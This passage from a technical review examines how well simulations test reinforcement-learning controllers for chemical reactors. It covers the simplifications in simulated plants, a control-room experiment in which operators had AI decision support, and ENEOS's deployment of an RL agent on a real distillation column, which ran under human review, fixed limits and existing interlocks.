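Some of the missing work is small. Someone could train an agent on the styrene reactor of Marques and Alvarez, give it the same safety constraint and repeat the three disturbances. That would complete the first four links, although the HAZOP would be very small.

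The evidence that complete studies are rare or absent comes from a limited search and the survey by Qi and colleagues, and it covers only published research. Companies seldom publish their HAZOPs, so a manufacturer could have completed all five links without outsiders knowing.

### Mixing, parameters, sensors and start-up

The textbook reactor has one temperature and one concentration because its equations assume perfect mixing. If a tenth of the liquid were at 360 K and the rest at 350 K, the average would be only 351 K, but the reaction would run twice as fast in the hot pocket as elsewhere. A model with two states cannot represent such a pocket, so testing an agent on it cannot show whether the agent would cope with one.

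The assumption that the tank is well mixed is especially doubtful for polymers, which thicken as they form. Marques and Alvarez describe their styrene reactor as having complex kinetics and high viscosity, but they simulate it as a well-mixed tank, so the study does not cover stirrer failure.

Simulated reactors also have exactly known parameters. In the textbook reactor, the number 8,750 in the exponent sets how strongly the reaction rate depends on temperature. If its true value were 1% lower and everything else stayed the same, the reaction would run 28% faster at 350 K, and a reactor that had been in balance with its 300 K coolant would start to heat at about 30 K/min. Engineers normally fit several parameters to the same measurements, so the errors partly cancel near the measured temperatures, but they cancel less well at the higher temperatures that a runaway would reach.

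Fewer studies assume perfect sensors. The Tennessee Eastman plant has measurement noise and slow composition analysers, which makes it more realistic than the small reactors. Agbo and Mehrpouyan name several causes of unsafe control actions, including a failed sensor, a lost signal and a valve that does not receive its command, but every sensor and valve keeps working in the three disturbances they simulated. The plant model includes a disturbance for a sticking valve, which would have matched their analysis better.

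Most tests begin with the plant already running, although accidents such as the Moerdijk explosion can happen during a restart. Some RL studies include start-up, such as the work on offline agents for the vinyl acetate reactor, but they mainly measure how quickly and accurately the reactor reaches its target.

### Whether the accident can happen in the simulation

In the textbook reactor model, a runaway appears only as a rising temperature. The model has no vapour or vessel wall, so it can't show the liquid boiling or the vessel bursting at 400 K. Boiling removes heat from the liquid and raises the pressure, so a simulation without it could overestimate the temperature and miss the pressure rise that would cause an explosion.

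The Tennessee Eastman model calculates pressure only up to the shutdown at 3,000 kPa, which is 105 kPa above the normal operating limit. At T2, the second reaction raised the pressure by about 32,000 psi per minute (about 3,700 kPa per second). At that rate, the pressure would rise 105 kPa in about 0.03 seconds, which is faster than any controller in these studies acts. A useful test for this kind of accident would have to check whether the controller keeps the plant away from the second reaction, and whether the relief device is large enough if the controller fails to do so.

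Simulations can include relief valves and other safety systems. Garcia put a relief valve on a simulated flash drum and observed when it opened. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *On integration of feedback control and safety systems*, studied how MPC interacts with a safety system on a simulated reactor in which methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal in 1984, reacts with water. An open relief valve changes the temperature and pressure that the controller regulates, so an agent trained without one opening might respond badly when it does.

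None of the six studies in the table simulates a toxic or flammable release, which would require modeling the leak and the spread of the cloud.

Loss of a utility, such as cooling water, electricity or compressed air, is easier to simulate, but studies rarely include it either. None of the process studies in the table cuts off the coolant.

A reactor model cannot represent some causes of accidents, such as the poorly managed scale-up described in *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*. A simulator can represent the larger reactor, but not the company's failure to follow its own procedures.

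### Who did the hazard studies

Neither of the two studies in the table that used HAZOP or STPA to set safety limits reports a multidisciplinary team. Marques and Alvarez both work at a school of chemical engineering, so they know the process, but their worksheet has no causes column. Operators and maintenance staff usually contribute a lot to that column because they have seen which valves stick and which alarms people ignore.

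Agbo and Mehrpouyan are computer scientists. Their method has safety and security experts meet to combine their analyses and relies on "domain experts" to classify the hazards, but the case study names no one in these roles. This may explain some of its weaker entries. For example, Agbo and Mehrpouyan attribute the simulated shutdowns partly to high reactor pressure, which a process engineer would probably have questioned because the highest pressure they report, 2,960 kPa, is below the shutdown limit.

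Even a full team would have had little to discuss about a benchmark plant. Tennessee Eastman, for example, has no maintenance records, operators or history of near misses. Researchers could give a team more to discuss by choosing a simulated plant with named chemicals, written procedures and a control room.

### People in a simulated control room

The formaldehyde plant in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this. The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg per hour of a 30% formaldehyde solution from methanol and air. It has six sections, from the methanol tank to the absorber, and 80 alarms, along with irrelevant ones that distract the operator. A second report on the experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), lists three hazards: loss of pressure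 in the methanol tank, air entering the tank and forming a flammable mixture, and an overheated reactor.

Forty-eight volunteers took part, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three had only on-screen procedures, and 25 also had a panel with AI advice. Each faced three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, so the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
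- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator switches to a backup that takes two minutes to start and slows a pump in the meantime.
- A temperature control in the heat-recovery section fails. The operator's first remedy does not work, a supervisor sends someone to the equipment, and the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating.

The advice came from two kinds of model. An influence diagram, which is a network of probabilities, decisions and costs, looked for combinations of readings that do not belong together. Its measure of conflict for readings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ is

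$$\text{conf} = \log \frac{P(e_1) \times \dots \times P(e_n)}{P(e_1, \dots, e_n)}.$$

Suppose the pressure control is on automatic 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time, but both occur together only 1% of the time. The fraction is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) divided by 0.01, or 9, so its logarithm is positive, which indicates a conflict. The diagram is then used to look for a fault that would explain the readings, such as a failed control valve.

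The diagram also predicts the next ten minutes and recommends the action with the lowest expected cost. It treats explosion and implosion of the tank as outcomes whose probabilities depend on the pressure, and it sets the cost of an explosion at about one million dollars. The simulation does not model the tank breaking.

The diagram can recommend only a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h. An RL agent trained for that fault then proposes a specific value, in this case 5.6 m³/h. If the agent's value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. The diagram thus works as a simple shield, and a person makes the final decision.

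The people with advice acted sooner:

| Scenario | Time to first action, without and with advice | Time to correct setting, without and with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 276 and 107 | 339 and 259 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 and 63 | 361 and 155 |
| Temperature control fails | 190 and 117 | 788 and 680 |

The paper gives no units for the times, but they are presumably in seconds. The time to first action differed by a statistically significant amount in the first two scenarios, and the time to the correct setting did so only in the second.

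Faster action did not clearly make the plant safer. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues found that the final consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. During the scenarios, people with advice also scored lower on questions about what was happening in the plant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these people relied too much on the panel, while those who worked through the procedures learned more about the situation. The paper's abstract says the advice can reduce workload, but only one of the six kinds of workload measured by questionnaire, frustration, differed significantly between the groups.

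The experiment cannot show how much the RL agents contributed, because no group received the diagram's advice without the agents. Much of the time saved may have come from the diagram detecting faults before an alarm sounded.

Conditions were also unusually favourable to the advice. The designers built the diagram from the same published equations as the simulator, so it modelled the plant almost exactly. They considered a diagram of the whole process infeasible for this work and built a smaller one for the third scenario. The designers had therefore prepared the system for the faults the volunteers faced, but a real plant would eventually produce a fault that nobody had prepared for.

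Even so, this simulation includes features that the reactor studies lack, most importantly human error. An STPA analyst could use it to test scenarios such as one in which the operator accepts the agent's setting although the sensor is wrong. The volunteers had no experience as operators, so experienced staff might behave differently.

### The ENEOS column

An RL agent has controlled part of a real distillation process, which purifies butadiene, for more than four years at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber and was part of JSR when the project began. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the automation company Yokogawa. PID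 control and more advanced conventional control had not managed the task.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, which learned on a simulator of the plant. A Yokogawa vice president writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the algorithm needed only about 30 learning trials. Yokogawa (2022) says the project team generated the simulator's model from the plant's design information, while Control Global says the team built it with actual plant data. Both could be true if engineers started from the design and adjusted the model to fit measurements. The difference matters because a model based only on design information would not include fouling, worn valves or later modifications.

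Before the simulator-trained agent controlled any valves, engineers checked its decisions against live data and past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. If they could not explain its behaviour, they went back to training. For the next six months, the agent only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the ones they accepted. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,500 chances to notice a bad recommendation during that period.

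The agent controlled the valves directly only after that, and within fixed limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. However, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

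Over the following year, the agent coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. It used 40% less steam than manual control, according to Yokogawa (2023). That announcement also says the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The original may have been good enough to keep, but the later account on Yokogawa's website says the company used information about the agent's behaviour on the plant to revise it, and that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown.

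The ENEOS deployment shows that a policy trained on a simulator can work on a real column. The companies have not published a comparison of the simulator's predictions with the plant's behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate it was. The reported successes depended on six months of human review and on existing protection. A manager at ENEOS Materials told a conference covered by Control Global that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier".

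The long record is better evidence about routine operation than about rare accidents. At 95% confidence, thirty-five days without a takeover are compatible with a true rate as high as one every 12 days or so. Four years without a problem caused by the model are compatible with up to about one such problem every 16 months. That bound is good for a controller backed by interlocks, but far too weak for one that has to prevent explosions by itself.

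The six months of advice also depended on the column being slow. An operator has time to review a valve setting every 15 minutes. In the start-up of the textbook reactor, a delay of about four seconds in switching to cold coolant was enough to lose the reactor. No operator could approve each command at that speed, so a project on such a reactor would need a substitute for the advice period. For example, the agent could run alongside the existing controller without acting, but then nobody would see how the reactor responded to its choices.

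None of the published accounts mentions a HAZOP or an STPA of the agent. The companies did plan how to respond to a malfunction of the AI system, and they evaluated its connections to the safety and alarm systems. They may well have done a hazard study without publishing it.

### When the plant differs from the model

Few results show how a process-control policy performs when it moves from a simulator to a plant that differs from it. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control*. Their premise is that training an agent on a model first may make it less dangerous for the agent to learn on a real process, though they note that the intricacy of industrial processes complicates this.

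Most of the other evidence comes from changing the simulator after training, as with the hotter feed in *PC-Gym* and the wind in *RL-STPA*. Those results suggest that policies can fail soon after conditions move outside those used in training, and that training under a wider range of conditions helps when designers know which ones to vary.

Conventional controllers have the same problem, as Song and colleagues' tests of an MPC with an inaccurate model showed. On a real reactor, their RL agents would also work from an inexact model, so the ranking of the controllers could change.

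Slight fouling of the cooling jacket can remove nearly all of a start-up rule's margin. Fouling happens in ordinary use, as deposits build up on the metal and slow the flow of heat. The rule for the textbook reactor switches to coolant at 280 K when the reactor reaches 345 K, with about 0.8 mol/L of reactant in the tank. With a clean jacket, the temperature then falls at about 14.5 K/min. If the jacket transfers 10% less heat, the temperature falls at only 0.9 K/min, even when the thermometer is accurate, the coolant arrives on time and the chemistry is exactly as modelled.

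Fouling can be modelled by changing an existing parameter, so designers could include it by varying how well the jacket transfers heat during training. A missing reaction is harder to include, because no setting of the existing parameters would produce it. Designers could partly test for such gaps by training the agent on one simulator and trying it on another with different physics, such as boiling or a second reaction. If the agent fails, they learn which assumption it depended on. They would still have to identify the physics to add, which is a task for the hazard study.

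### Why simple simulations are still useful

A researcher who works with two-state reactors could argue that realism takes a lot of work and is often unnecessary. A simulated reactor can be run to the point of runaway a thousand times without damage, which is impossible with a real one. Song and colleagues put each RL controller through 36,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, a total of 300 hours of operation spent looking for unsafe conditions. The 35-day trial at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, but its operators were trying to avoid such conditions.

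Small models also make results repeatable. The revised Tennessee Eastman program can give two research groups the same random disturbance, which no real plant can do. If both groups use the same reactor, they can compare a penalty with a shield without the plant causing any difference in results. Several studies share the textbook reactor or the MathWorks reactor for this reason.

Simple models also make results easier to check. In the textbook reactor, one equation gives the temperature at which full cooling stops working, so anyone can check whether a shield has that temperature right. In a simulator with hundreds of states, a strange result could come from the agent, the shield, the numerical solver or a mistake in the plant model. A numerical error like the one that made Rosenthal's distillation gate go wrong is easier to recognise in a simple model.

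These advantages support using simple plants to develop methods and rule out bad controllers. If an agent loses control of a perfectly mixed reactor with an accurate thermometer, its designers have little reason to expect it to do better on a real one. Success in simulation is much weaker evidence than failure, because the real plant will have faults that the model left out. Methods may also rank differently on a real plant. A method that needs an exact model, such as a precomputed invariant set, has an advantage when the plant's equations are known, but may lose it when engineers have to estimate them.
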